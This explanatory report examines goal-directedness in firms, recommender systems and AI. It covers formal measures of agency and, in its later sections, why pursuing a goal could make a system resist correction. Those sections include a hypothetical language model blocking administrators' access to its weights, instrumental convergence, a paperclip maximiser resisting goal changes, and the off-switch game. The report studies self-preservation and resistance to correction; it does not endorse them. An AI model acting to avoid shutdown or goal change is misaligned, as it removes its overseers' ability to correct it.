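# Goal-directedness in firms and software: whether they pursue objectives in ways that resist correction

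## Background: goals, firms, software and correction

Goal-directedness is how far a system's behaviour can be explained as working towards a particular outcome. Economists often describe firms as maximising profit. Critics of social media describe its products as maximising engagement, the time and attention users give them. AI safety researchers describe AI systems in the same terms, and worry that a system pursuing an outcome may act against people who try to stop or change it.

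Such action would take different forms in different cases. In September 2025 Amazon settled a lawsuit in which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer-protection regulator, had accused it of enrolling people in Prime, its paid membership, without their knowledge. According to JURIST's *FTC settles Amazon Prime deceptive practices suit for $2.5B* (2025), the court order requires Amazon to simplify cancellation. The managers of a firm under such an order could resist by complying late, or by replacing the old sign-up and cancellation screens with new ones that have the same effect.

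Suppose an engineer at a video platform removes viewing time from the formula that ranks videos. The formula cannot prevent this, but if people then watch less, a manager may tell the engineer to put viewing time back.

Finally, suppose an operator halts an AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own) mid-task. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, give a hypothetical example of resistance in which a language model tries to block administrators' access to its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. Here the software itself resists. In the ranking case only people resist, and in Amazon's case, whether the system itself resists depends on whether the managers count as part of it.

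### The terms

A system is whatever an observer draws a boundary around to explain its behaviour. One example is a thermostat that turns a heater on when the room falls below 20 degrees Celsius and off again above that. Another is a retailer that sells goods and memberships through a website, and this report uses Amazon where a real case helps. A third is a video recommender, the software that picks the next clip for each user, such as the one behind TikTok's "For You" feed. The boundary matters a lot for the recommender, because only a system that includes TikTok the company has lawyers who could contest a correction.

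A system's goal is an outcome that its behaviour tends to bring about and that helps explain that behaviour. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) gives the example of a small business that aims to remain solvent, and points out that a goal may not be stated anywhere, so observers have to infer it from what people do. A retailer may name one goal in its annual report while its decisions fit another.

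A policy is the rule, possibly random, that a system uses to pick an action in each situation. The thermostat's policy can be written in one line. A recommender's policy takes in a user's viewing history and returns a clip.

A utility function gives each outcome a number, so that an observer can describe the system as choosing the outcome with the highest number. When outcomes are uncertain, the observer multiplies each number by the probability of its outcome and adds the results. If a retailer's utility is its profit in dollars, it will prefer an even chance of $3 million or nothing to a certain $1 million, because the gamble is worth $1.5 million on average. A more cautious retailer would need a utility function in which the third million counts for less than the first.

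Coherence is the degree to which all of a system's choices fit one fixed utility function. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, a survey for mathematicians, sets out the classical result, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved. It concerns preferences between lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes, and it assumes four things about them:

- The chooser can compare any two lotteries (completeness).
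- The preferences never run in a circle (transitivity).
- A tiny change in the probabilities does not abruptly reverse a preference (continuity).
- Mixing both lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves the preference as it was (independence).

Given these conditions, there is a utility function u such that the chooser weakly prefers lottery L to lottery M exactly when Σ L(ω)u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω)u(ω), where each sum runs over all outcomes ω. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, which can differ as they do between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

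Incoherent preferences can lose a firm money. Suppose a retailer prefers supplier A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a small fee to switch to a supplier it prefers. After three switches, it is back with its original supplier and has paid three fees. Levine infers that competition may select for agents that look like maximisers even if nobody designed them that way. This is a reason to expect coherence in firms, but the strength of the pressure is an empirical question, and many inconsistencies are never exposed to a rival who could exploit them.

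A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for what somebody wants. Levine gives the example of a recommender whose makers intend it to benefit users but leave "benefit" undefined and measure success by time on the platform. Content that leaves people angry or misinformed can then score well because it holds their attention. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) connects the problem to Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

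Correction is an attempt by someone with authority over a system to stop it or to change its objective or behaviour. Turning the thermostat's dial down to 18 degrees is a correction. Corrigibility is the property of accepting correction without acting to prevent it. Hudson (2025) calls a goal corrigible if it creates no incentive to avoid proper updates or shutdown. *Corrigibility Transformation* requires the goal to allow changes that people request through designated channels. Under both definitions, a system can ignore a stranger's instruction and still be corrigible. The thermostat meets both because nothing it can do affects the dial.

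### Built for a goal, or pursuing one

A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees but does not look for new ways to do so. Levine shows this with a thermostat wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the temperature drops, the thermostat's signal for heat runs the air conditioner, which cools the room further. A caretaker with the same target would notice the cold and swap the wires back.

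In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) distinguish a system's purpose, which is what a designer or training process optimised it to do, from its goal, which is what the system itself optimises for. A bottle cap has a purpose but no goal. It holds water in because a person searched through possible shapes and chose one that does. They define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective the system explicitly represents. Whether a system is an optimiser therefore depends on how it works inside, and two systems can behave identically even if only one of them is an optimiser.

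A system's goal can also differ from its purpose. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that is trained in mazes where every door is red and rewarded for reaching a door. In mazes with blue doors and scattered red objects, it may still go to the doors, or it may go to whatever is red. Either goal would have earned it the same score in training.

There is a wide range of systems between a thermostat and a full maximiser. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, starts with a thermostat, adds a better algorithm, then control of the windows, and ends with a system that upgrades the house, buys research and builds a mining empire, all to hold a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit (20 degrees Celsius). She argues that many useful systems could stay near the thermostat end of this range. A very long list of rules of the form "if X, then Y" might tidy a house reliably without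 searching for ways to make it tidier. The difference matters a great deal for correction, because a list of rules would obstruct someone coming to switch it off only if one of the rules happened to have that effect, while a good enough planner could work out how to obstruct them, provided that its search reached that far.

Suppose the recommender predicts how long a user would watch each available clip and shows the clip with the highest prediction. By Hubinger and colleagues' definition, it is a fairly pure optimiser, but it searches only a list of clips, and no clip on the list prevents an engineer from changing the formula. A second, slower search may also be going on around the software, carried out by people. If engineers try out each new version on some of the users and keep the version that people watch longest, the product comes to serve viewing time in many respects, such as its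 layout and notifications, that the software never searched over.

A retailer differs from a thermostat because it contains people who can find new ways to pursue a goal. The FTC says the settlement requires Amazon to give customers a clear button to decline Prime and bars it from labeling that button "No, I don't want Free Shipping." A team that wanted the sign-ups could quickly invent another discouraging label. Correcting a retailer can therefore require continued supervision, unlike turning down a thermostat. Regulatory Oversight's *Amazon settles FTC lawsuit highlighting regulatory scrutiny of subscription practices* (2025) reports that the settlement also requires Amazon to engage an independent supervisor.

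Goal-directedness is therefore a property of a system's behaviour, separate from optimisation, which is a property of its mechanism. A list of rules for tidying a particular house could score high on goal-directedness in that house without being an optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues assume that internal search is enough to produce coherent objectives, but concede in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

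### What a firm is, and what a software product is

A firm here means a legal person that can own property, sign contracts and answer lawsuits in its own name. Shareholders own it and elect directors. The directors appoint and oversee managers, and the managers direct the staff. Any of these people can leave, and the firm will still have its debts and other obligations.

The philosopher Christian List (2021) addresses the suspicion that talk of a firm's goals is shorthand for the goals of these people. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, which compares organised groups with AI, he argues that social scientists cannot make sense of what some organisations do without treating them as agents, and that this gives provisional grounds for believing that they are agents. He thinks the argument holds even when members disagree, as long as treating the organisation as an agent still helps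 explain what it does. On his account, an agent has states that represent how things are, states that encode how it would like things to be, and a capacity to act on both. A retailer meets these conditions with its sales forecasts, profit targets and workforce. On a generous reading, a thermostat also meets them with its sensor, set point and switch, so meeting them is little evidence that a system would resist correction.

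A deployed software product consists of code, usually one or more trained models, and a company that keeps revising both. Isola (2026), in *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA*, similarly describes addictive design as a configuration of the whole service. Infinite scroll and autoplay keep a session going, notifications restart it, and algorithms use the data from each session to choose what comes next. "The algorithm" that people complain about is one component, and replacing it may change less than they hope if the company keeps testing every version against the same proxy.

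### Who can correct them

Developers have the most direct access to a software product. They can edit the ranking formula, retrain the model or withdraw the product, though normally only with a manager's consent. The company's owners act less directly, by electing directors who can replace the managers. At a firm like Amazon, the staff who design the checkout pages can likewise change them directly, but normally need a manager's consent. B99.9 FM's *Amazon to pay $2.5 Billion to settle FTC case* relays the FTC's claim that internal documents show Amazon rejecting or delaying design changes that would have simplified cancellation. Amazon settled without admitting or denying wrongdoing.

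Regulators and courts correct firms from outside. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA) gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, authority over the largest platforms. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, of 6 November 2026, the Commission objects that the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, including videos about sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission suggested remedies that included disabling viewing time as a signal for recommendations, according to The Straits Times' *EU tells TikTok to change ‘harmful’ For You feed*. This is the hypothetical engineer's change, backed by a possible fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. It is not yet an order, and the Commission must send preliminary findings before it adopts a decision, according to the text of the law in Prighter's *Chapter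 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*. TikTok told reporters that the findings were "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Boston 25 News' *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*.

Users are a harder case, because correction requires authority. A viewer who dislikes a feed can leave, but that does not by itself correct the feed. The DSA gives users some authority by obliging platforms that offer several ways of ordering content to let them select and modify their preferred option at any time. Social Media Today's *Meta May Be Forced To Offer Default Chronological Timelines* describes a Dutch ruling that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had to make its feeds without algorithmic ranking easier to reach. Bits of Freedom, the digital-rights group that brought the case, complained that the app always opened on the algorithmically ranked feed, even after a user had chosen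 the alternative. Meta said it would appeal.

### Three questions for the evidence

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) separates the questions of whether a system pursues goals, which goals it pursues, and how those goals relate to its behaviour. The same questions can be asked about firms and software products, and the behaviour of interest here is resistance to correction.

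Good results on some measure do not show that a firm or program has a goal, since a bottle cap, which has none, gets good results too. Researchers have proposed formal measures of goal-directedness, though Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that any of them can be objective.

In the Dutch case, Bits of Freedom says that Meta steers people to the ranked feed because it can show more targeted advertising there. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, says that people whom the company moved to unranked feeds used the app less and reported being less happy with it over time. We would expect Meta to choose this design whether it was pursuing advertising revenue or user satisfaction, so the design alone doesn't show which goal it has. A case in which the two goals call for different designs would help. Even then, some ambiguity would remain about how finely to describe the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard ask how one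 could distinguish the goal of winning a tennis match from the goal of winning it by a certain margin.

It can be hard to tell whether a firm's goal causes its resistance. If Amazon did delay simpler cancellation, its pursuit of profit might explain the delay. That would make it goal-driven resistance once someone with authority was pressing for the change. But the delay might equally come from slow approval procedures that serve no goal of the firm (inertia), or from managers protecting their own sign-up figures (defence by beneficiaries). Open opposition is ambiguous too. When the Commission criticised TikTok's design features in February 2026, a TikTok spokesperson promised to challenge the findings "through every means available to us", according to Computer Weekly's *European Commission*. A company that cares only about engagement would say that, and so would a company that sincerely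 believes the regulator has its facts wrong. Both have a legal right to reply before the Commission decides.

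## When a system counts as pursuing a goal, and how strongly

Every possible behaviour maximises some utility function. An observer could record everything a system does in a year and write a utility function that assigns 1 to that exact history and 0 to every other. The system would maximise that function perfectly, whatever it did. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used this fact to argue that coherence does not imply goal-directed behaviour. A post on the forum LessWrong, *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, reduces his argument to two premises, that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that some behaviour is not goal-directed. So we learn nothing about whether a system has a goal from the fact that it maximises some utility function.

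The trick works even on the retailer whose circular preferences among suppliers cost it three fees. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* argues that no history of behaviour can prove an agent incoherent, because the agent may rank that history above all others. The retailer, for example, might like paying fees. This explanation fails if the utility function may depend only on the firm's supplier and its cash at the end of the year, with more cash always better. No such function fits a firm that pays three fees and ends up with its original supplier. How much the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem rules out therefore depends on what counts as an outcome, which the theorem does not specify.

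There are other ways to make a goal fit anything. A utility function that assigns zero to every outcome makes all actions equally good. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) point out in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that an observer could credit a rock with the goal of convincing people that it is a rock.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, disagrees with Shah about whether coherence leads to goal-directed behaviour, by which she means reliably acting to make some favoured outcomes more likely. Her claim is about how pressure changes systems over time, so it is compatible with Shah's logical point. A useful account of goals must still exclude some systems. The three main candidates are based on how well a goal predicts behaviour, how behaviour would change if actions had different effects, and what is inside the system.

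### Goals that help to predict

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system has a goal if assuming one is a good way to predict what it does. In this approach, which he called the intentional stance, the observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it would believe and want, and expects it to act accordingly. Under the physical stance, the observer predicts from physics instead. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses some of his examples. Newton's laws predict the whole path of a falling stone, while assuming that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves the shape of its path unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case because "if it is colder than the setting, heat" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple and predict the same things.

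Orseau and colleagues turn this into a calculation. A system is a device if a rule from inputs to outputs describes it best, and an agent if a goal does. The observer starts with even odds, lists possible rules and possible goals, and works out how probable each would have made the system's actions. If G is the average of these probabilities over the goals and R is the average over the rules, then Bayes' rule gives

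P(agent | actions) = G / (G + R).

The ideal version gives shorter descriptions more weight in both averages. This deals with Shah's problem, because a goal tailored to one exact history usually takes about as long to describe as the history itself, and so gets almost no weight.

They tested the method on a triangle moving around a small simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The rules on their list picked each move from the kind of square ahead and the previous move. The goals were the four balloons, and the method allowed for errors in pursuing them. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the method classified it as a device, at odds of hundreds of millions to one. When it went straight to a balloon, the method classified it as an agent, at more than 900 to one. It was still classified as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, so a system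 can be bad at reaching its goal and still count as having one.

In one test, a triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned towards another. It was better described as an agent if the list of possible agents included ones that change goals midway, but as a device if the list included only agents with fixed goals. Managers often change their targets, so an analyst who allows a firm only one permanent goal may wrongly conclude that it has none.

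By this standard, a recommender fairly clearly has a goal. Writing out its rule could take millions of numbers, while "it shows whatever this person will watch longest" takes one line, though that line only helps an observer who can estimate viewing times. Orseau and colleagues make a similar point about a network inside AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. The network plays well even without looking ahead, and "it wants to win" describes it far more briefly than its weights do. Whether a retailer counts as pursuing profit depends on the firm. If it adds 30% to the cost of everything it sells, that rule will predict its prices better than assuming it pursues profit. The profit assumption may predict better if the firm's prices move with the season and with what rivals charge.

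Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this method uses only a system's actual behavior. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe stops the water as well as anything could, so the method may class it as an agent. They add that the method works poorly when a system has very few options, because no description of a single yes-or-no choice is much shorter than the choice itself.

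### Goals that respond to changed circumstances

Kenton and colleagues propose instead that a system is an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects. The rock fails this test because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm passes if it would change its prices on learning that its customers had become more sensitive to them. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts the same idea but calls it "functional agency" to distinguish it from conscious experience. A retailer can have functional agency without being conscious.

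The test works by experiment. In one example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten, and the floor is icy, so one time in four the mouse slips and ends up on the side it didn't choose. Its best choice is to go right. Now suppose the experimenter changes the odds so that the cheese is on the right only one time in ten, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. A mouse that wants cheese will switch to going left. If the experimenter then makes the ice so slippery that the mouse slips three times in four, it should go back to choosing right. A mouse that only had a habit of turning right would choose right throughout.

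Experiments of this kind can also distinguish what a system pursues for its own sake from what it pursues as a means to something else. The experimenter stops a variable from affecting anything else, then changes how the system's actions influence that variable. If the system still adapts, it is pursuing the variable for its own sake. For example, a retailer that keeps prices low and wins market share might be pursuing market share itself or the profits that market share will bring later. A branch that is about to close approximates this experiment, because its share of the local market will soon be worth nothing. If the managers keep cutting prices there to win customers, they probably care about market share itself.

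Levine's thermostat fails the test for agency on its own, because it cools a cold room further when somebody connects it to an air conditioner. But Kenton and colleagues point out that its designers would have built it differently if they had known what it would control, so the thermostat and its designers together count as an agent. They say the same of most systems that learn by trial and error, because the policy is fixed once training stops, and only retraining would adapt it to a world where its actions had different effects.

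The same distinction applies to the recommender. A frozen version shows different clips to people with different histories, but it always follows the same rule, so it is not an agent on this account. A version that the company keeps retraining is an agent. Critics worry that recommenders push people towards extreme views because extreme views make clicks easier to predict. One proposed remedy is to reward the software for the clicks that a model of the user predicts instead of actual clicks. Kenton and colleagues show that this may not help. If the model of the user is based on past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations will change the model's predictions, and therefore the recommendations. The software would still be adapting to its influence on people's opinions.

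A retailer passes the causal test more easily than either of these because it employs people to notice when customers or costs change. Even the retailer that marks everything up by 30% might pass, if its managers would drop the rule once it started losing them money.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, raise some problems with the causal account, although two of them had helped develop it. An analyst can diagram the same mouse with or without separate variables for the rules of its world, and the algorithm in *Discovering Agents* finds an agent in only one of the diagrams. The algorithm also gives only a yes-or-no answer and is hard to run on real systems.

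### Goals as internal states

The structural account is List's test, which he and fellow philosopher Philip Pettit developed for groups such as companies and committees. It requires a system to have representing states, motivating states and a capacity to act on both, which rules out rocks and bottle caps. It also rules out a list of "if X, then Y" rules for tidying a house, because no part of the list encodes how the house should end up.

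Like the thermostat, the recommender qualifies under the structural account even when frozen, because its predictions of viewing time represent the world and its formula for ranking clips motivates its choices. The causal account gives a different answer, and the two accounts also suggest different ways to correct the product. An engineer who follows the structural account would edit the formula, while one who follows the causal account would worry more about the process that keeps producing new formulas.

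A retailer has many candidates for motivating states, which is a problem because they can conflict. The finance department may have a profit target while the marketing department has a target for sign-ups. List and Pettit use a voting example to show that even majority votes among consistent people can give a group inconsistent views. However, people can read a firm's targets, which they cannot do with most neural networks.

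Rajcic and Søgaard tested a simple way to read a network's goals from its weights. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to identify the task from the weights. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that networks do not store goals in any standard form, because many different sets of weights can do the same job. This is weak evidence about larger systems. The networks were very simple, and the classifier was given only their raw weights, not what they compute from a given input. Rajcic and Søgaard also concede that the choice of classifier may explain the failure, although they tried two kinds.

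They also have a more general worry, that a system's goal can depend partly on its surroundings. A mouse, for example, might search for cheese while representing it only as something yellow. The same difficulty arises with Hubinger and colleagues' maze agent, which might be seeking doors or red things. Someone who found a representation of "red" inside it would still need to know which mazes it would be in to predict whether it would go to the doors.

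### Measuring how strongly a system pursues a goal

MacDermott and colleagues wanted a measure that comes in degrees. Theirs, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), is a version of the predictive account. A decision is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that the hypothesis that it optimises that function predicts it well. Their simplest example is another mouse, this time with no ice, which can see or smell whether the cheese is on its left or its right. The calculation goes as follows:

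1. Draw a causal model of the situation. Here it contains the position of the cheese, the mouse's move, and whether the mouse gets the cheese.
2. Choose a decision and a utility function to test. Here the decision is the mouse's move, and the utility is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it does not.
3. Work out how a system with that utility function would behave at every level of competence. At each level, take the policy that is as random as possible (the one with maximum entropy), so as to assume nothing else about the system. For a single decision, this policy picks option d with probability exp(β·u(d)) / Σ exp(β·u(d′)), where u(d) is the expected utility of d and the sum runs over all the options. The number β stands for competence. At zero the choice is random, and as β grows the best option becomes almost certain. Negative values favour the worst option.
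4. Find the β that best predicts what the system actually does, judged by the average logarithm of the probability that it gives to the system's actions.
5. Subtract the average that pure chance would give.

Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese with probability 0.8. The best β is ln 2, or about 0.69, because exp(0.69) is 2, exp(−0.69) is 0.5, and 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8. The average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, which is about −0.50. Guessing at random between two options gives ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's score is therefore −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. If the mouse always went to the cheese, the best prediction would give that choice probability 1, so the log probability would be 0 and the score would be 0.69, the maximum for two options.

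Another example is a retailer that chooses between two prices each week and picks the more profitable one 90% of the time. The gap in profit between the two prices is the same every week. The average log probability is 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1, or about −0.325. Chance again gives −0.693, so the score is 0.693 − 0.325, or about 0.37. Measuring profit in cents instead of dollars would not change the score, because β would shrink to compensate.

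MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a purely random one. A score of 0.37 means that each choice typically multiplies the odds in favour of profit-seeking over coin-flipping by about 1.4. Ten such choices would turn even odds into about 40 to 1. For the mouse, ten choices would give only about 7 to 1. The scale isn't linear, so the retailer scores just over half the maximum even though it makes the right choice nine times in ten. The maximum also grows with the number of options. It would be about 2.3 with ten prices to choose from, so comparisons between systems have to account for how many options each had.

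The assumption of equal stakes matters because, under the model, mistakes are rarer when more is at stake. Suppose the retailer is right 99% of the time in half of the weeks, when about three times as much is at stake, and 81% of the time in the other half. It is still right 90% of the time overall, but its score rises to about 0.42. If it were right 90% of the time in both halves, its score would fall below 0.37.

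The effect may be large in practice. MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a simulated grid where a walker must reach a goal without stepping off a cliff. Measured against the grid's built-in reward, the best policy scored 37.8 over the whole task, while a policy that departed from the best move a tenth of the time scored only 2.4. The researchers don't explain the drop, but it probably occurred because the errors fell everywhere, including next to the cliff, where a walker pursuing the reward would be least likely to err.

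They also made the goal easier to reach by extending it from one square to three, and the score of the best policy fell from 37.8 to 16.8. More policies do well when the goal is easy, so success is weaker evidence that the system was aiming for it. Similarly, nearly any policy will keep the small business solvent in a boom, so its survival shows little about what the owner wants.

### What a score cannot settle

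A system that scores high for one goal may score just as high for another. For example, a retailer might sell mugs and lamps that cost it $6 each, and be able to price each product at $10 or $12.

| | Units sold at $10 | Units sold at $12 | Revenue at $10 | Revenue at $12 | Profit at $10 | Profit at $12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mugs | 100 | 90 | $1,000 | $1,080 | $400 | $540 |
| Lamps | 100 | 80 | $1,000 | $960 | $400 | $480 |

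For mugs, a price of $12 brings in more revenue and more profit. A firm that charges $12 for mugs in 90% of weeks therefore scores 0.37 for both goals, and watching its mug prices for another year won't show which one it is pursuing. Only its lamp prices can show that, because a firm pursuing revenue would charge $10 for lamps and a firm pursuing profit would charge $12.

Even with lamps, the raw score doesn't show whether a firm is pursuing a goal or working against it. In MacDermott and colleagues' definition, a policy that always does worst on a utility function scores as high as one that always does best, because both are equally unlikely to be accidents. A firm that charged $12 for lamps in 90% of weeks would therefore score 0.37 for revenue as well as for profit. They suggest making the score negative when a policy does worse than chance, which would change the revenue score to −0.37.

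The measure also has trouble distinguishing a final goal from a step towards it. Suppose the clips that a recommender shows can affect advertising revenue only through viewing time. MacDermott and colleagues prove that, when the scores allow any utility function over each quantity, the recommender must score at least as high for viewing time as for advertising revenue, even if revenue is its final goal. An observer who wants evidence of a long-term goal can therefore look for its short-term steps. But the score won't show whether a company would stop caring about viewing time if it found another way to sell advertising.

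More data cannot remove every ambiguity about a system's goals. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) treat behaviour as the result of two unknowns, a reward function (what the agent wants) and a planner (how it turns wants into actions, including its biases and mistakes). Even if an observer knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation, every reward function fits that behaviour when paired with a suitable planner. The proof is that a planner could produce the same behaviour whatever the reward is.

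Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out such a planner, however absurd it seems. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. The simplest explanations include an agent that wants nothing and acts by habit, and an agent that wants to do exactly what it does. Any sensible explanation also has an opposite of about the same length, in which the agent wants the reverse and is reliably bad at getting it. Our retailer might be pursuing profit with a 10% error rate, or trying to lose money and failing 90% of the time.

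Nobody would take the second reading seriously, but the problem also has a more realistic version. Suppose the retailer charges $10 for lamps. It may want to maximize revenue and understand its customers perfectly. Or it may want to maximize profit and wrongly believe that only 65 people would buy a lamp at $12, so it expects a profit of $390 at that price and $400 at $10. The two firms behave identically, but only the profit-seeking one would welcome better market research.

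Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what agents want or how they err, and that these can't come from behaviour alone. They note that people infer each other's goals every day, and conclude that people must share many such assumptions. Some are easy to defend for a retailer, such as the assumption that it doesn't hire analysts in order to lose money. Internal records can also help. A sales forecast of 65 lamps would be strong evidence of what the firm was trying to do, unless it was written to impress the board.

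### Whether goal-directedness depends on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard think MEG has a deeper problem than missing data. If the mouse is in a grid with no cheese, wandering is as good a way to get cheese as any other. If a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up there whichever way it goes, random moves are again as good as the best ones. MEG gives a score of zero for a goal that the system cannot influence, which seems right. But Rajcic and Søgaard object that zero is then also the highest possible score, so every behaviour is equally goal-directed towards the cheese.

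This objection is weaker if the score measures evidence of goal-directedness, as MacDermott and colleagues say it does. A retailer whose prices the government fixes would score zero for pursuing profit through its pricing, however much its managers wanted profit, because it has had no chance to show that goal in its prices.

Their point about several agents is harder to answer. If two mice can watch each other and compete for the same cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do. Methods from game theory can handle small cases, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Firms are nearly always in this position. When a petrol station sells at a loss for a month, its owner may be making mistakes or trying to drive out the station across the road. A model that treats the other station as part of the environment, rather than as an agent,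 will count the whole month as evidence against the owner pursuing profit.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from these problems that a score shows how well a formal model fits a system, not any underlying property of the system. They also base this conclusion on the difficulty of saying how detailed the description of a goal should be.

Abel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a definition of agency with four conditions: the system must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adjust its actions to pursue that goal. They argue that an observer has to make a choice before applying any of these. The observer must decide whether the recommender ends at the software or includes the company, and what makes a goal meaningful. Without a standard for meaningful goals, a broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees would have the goal of setting the room to 20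 degrees. Observers may also differ on whether a fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adapting. Abel and colleagues call the full set of choices a reference frame. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work, but the people who build the measures largely agree with them. Kenton and colleagues write that what counts as a decision or a utility depends on which variables the analyst includes. MacDermott and colleagues warn that nearly any policy gets a perfect score if the goal may refer to the system's own actions, which is Shah's problem again, so they leave those actions out of the goal.

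A measure that is relative to a stated model can still yield predictions that turn out wrong, so the choice of frame isn't just a matter of taste. Suppose one analyst treats a recommender's software as the system, while another treats the whole company as the system and viewing time as its goal. An engineer then removes viewing time from the ranking formula. The first analyst expects viewing to fall and stay down. The second expects the company to win it back within months, perhaps with more notifications. Whether viewing recovers is a fact about the company and doesn't depend on which frame an analyst chose. Abel and colleagues suggest that observers might choose frames by how well they predict or explain, and Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful tools if people state their assumptions and stick to suitable settings.

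MacDermott and colleagues' score describes behaviour in the conditions where it was measured, and they note that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they lead into different situations. Their method also requires being able to run other policies in the same environment, which someone studying a firm from its records cannot do. A score is therefore limited in what it can show about correction. A retailer's weekly prices may closely fit a goal of maximising profit for years in which no regulator intervenes. When one does, the managers face choices that were not in the data, such as whether to comply, delay or appeal. Predicting those choices requires assuming that the goal that fitted the prices also governs them.

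## Why pursuing a goal could make a system resist correction

Suppose a retailer's managers do whatever they expect to bring in the most profit, and a regulator plans to order them to replace a confusing cancellation page that earns the firm $5 million a year. Complying would lower profit, so if the managers learn of the order in advance and can block it for less than complying would cost, their goal gives them a reason to do so. They would have this reason even if they didn't dislike the regulator or value their independence for its own sake.

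The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro applied this reasoning to machines in 2008. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) summarises his point that a robot otherwise indifferent to death must still avoid it if dying would prevent the robot from achieving its goal. The paper also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version, that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead.

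The argument also applies to attempts to change a system's goal. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses the stock example of an AI system whose goal is to maximize the number of paperclips in the world. If somebody changed its goal to minimizing that number, there would probably be fewer paperclips, so the system has a reason against the change, judged by its current goal. Nearly any other goal would give a system similar reasons to keep operating and to keep that goal unchanged. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that many different final goals give reason to seek the same means.

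### When the argument applies

Pursuing a goal gives a system a reason to resist correction only if its choices take into account that someone may stop or change it. A recommender that predicts only viewing times does not account for this possibility, so it won't resist an engineer's edit.

The goal must also concern what happens after the correction takes effect. In Grace's example, a player who mainly wants to win a timed chess game has no reason to stop and gather resources for improving at chess. Similarly, a manager who cares only about this quarter's profit has no reason to fight an order that takes effect next year.

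The system also needs some means of influencing the people who are correcting it, such as lawyers, persuasive arguments or access to its own off switch. And resistance must cost less than it saves. If V is how well the system expects its goal to go without the correction, W is how well it expects the goal to go with it, q is the chance that resistance prevents the correction, and c is the cost of resisting, then resistance pays when

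q × (V − W) > c.

If the retailer's managers think an appeal has a 20% chance of letting them keep the cancellation page for another year, the appeal is worth $1 million to them. They would gain by spending $300,000 on lawyers, but not if the publicity would cost them another $2 million in lost customers.

A strong goal does not guarantee that a system will resist correction. A Go program can be almost perfectly goal-directed towards winning and still not resist its operator, because it searches only over moves on the board.

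### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied the incentive to resist correction in a simple game between a robot and a person who can press its off switch. The robot's objective is to do what is best for the person, but it lacks the information to determine whether a proposed action would help or harm her. It can bypass her, for example by disabling the switch, and act at once. It can also switch itself off, or defer to her by reporting its plan and waiting for her to allow the action or press the switch.

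Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and that switching the system off is worth 0. She knows which it is, but makes the wrong choice with probability e.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a person who never errs | 10 | 0 | 6 |
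| Defer to a person who errs with probability e | 10(1 − e) | −10e | 6 − 10e |

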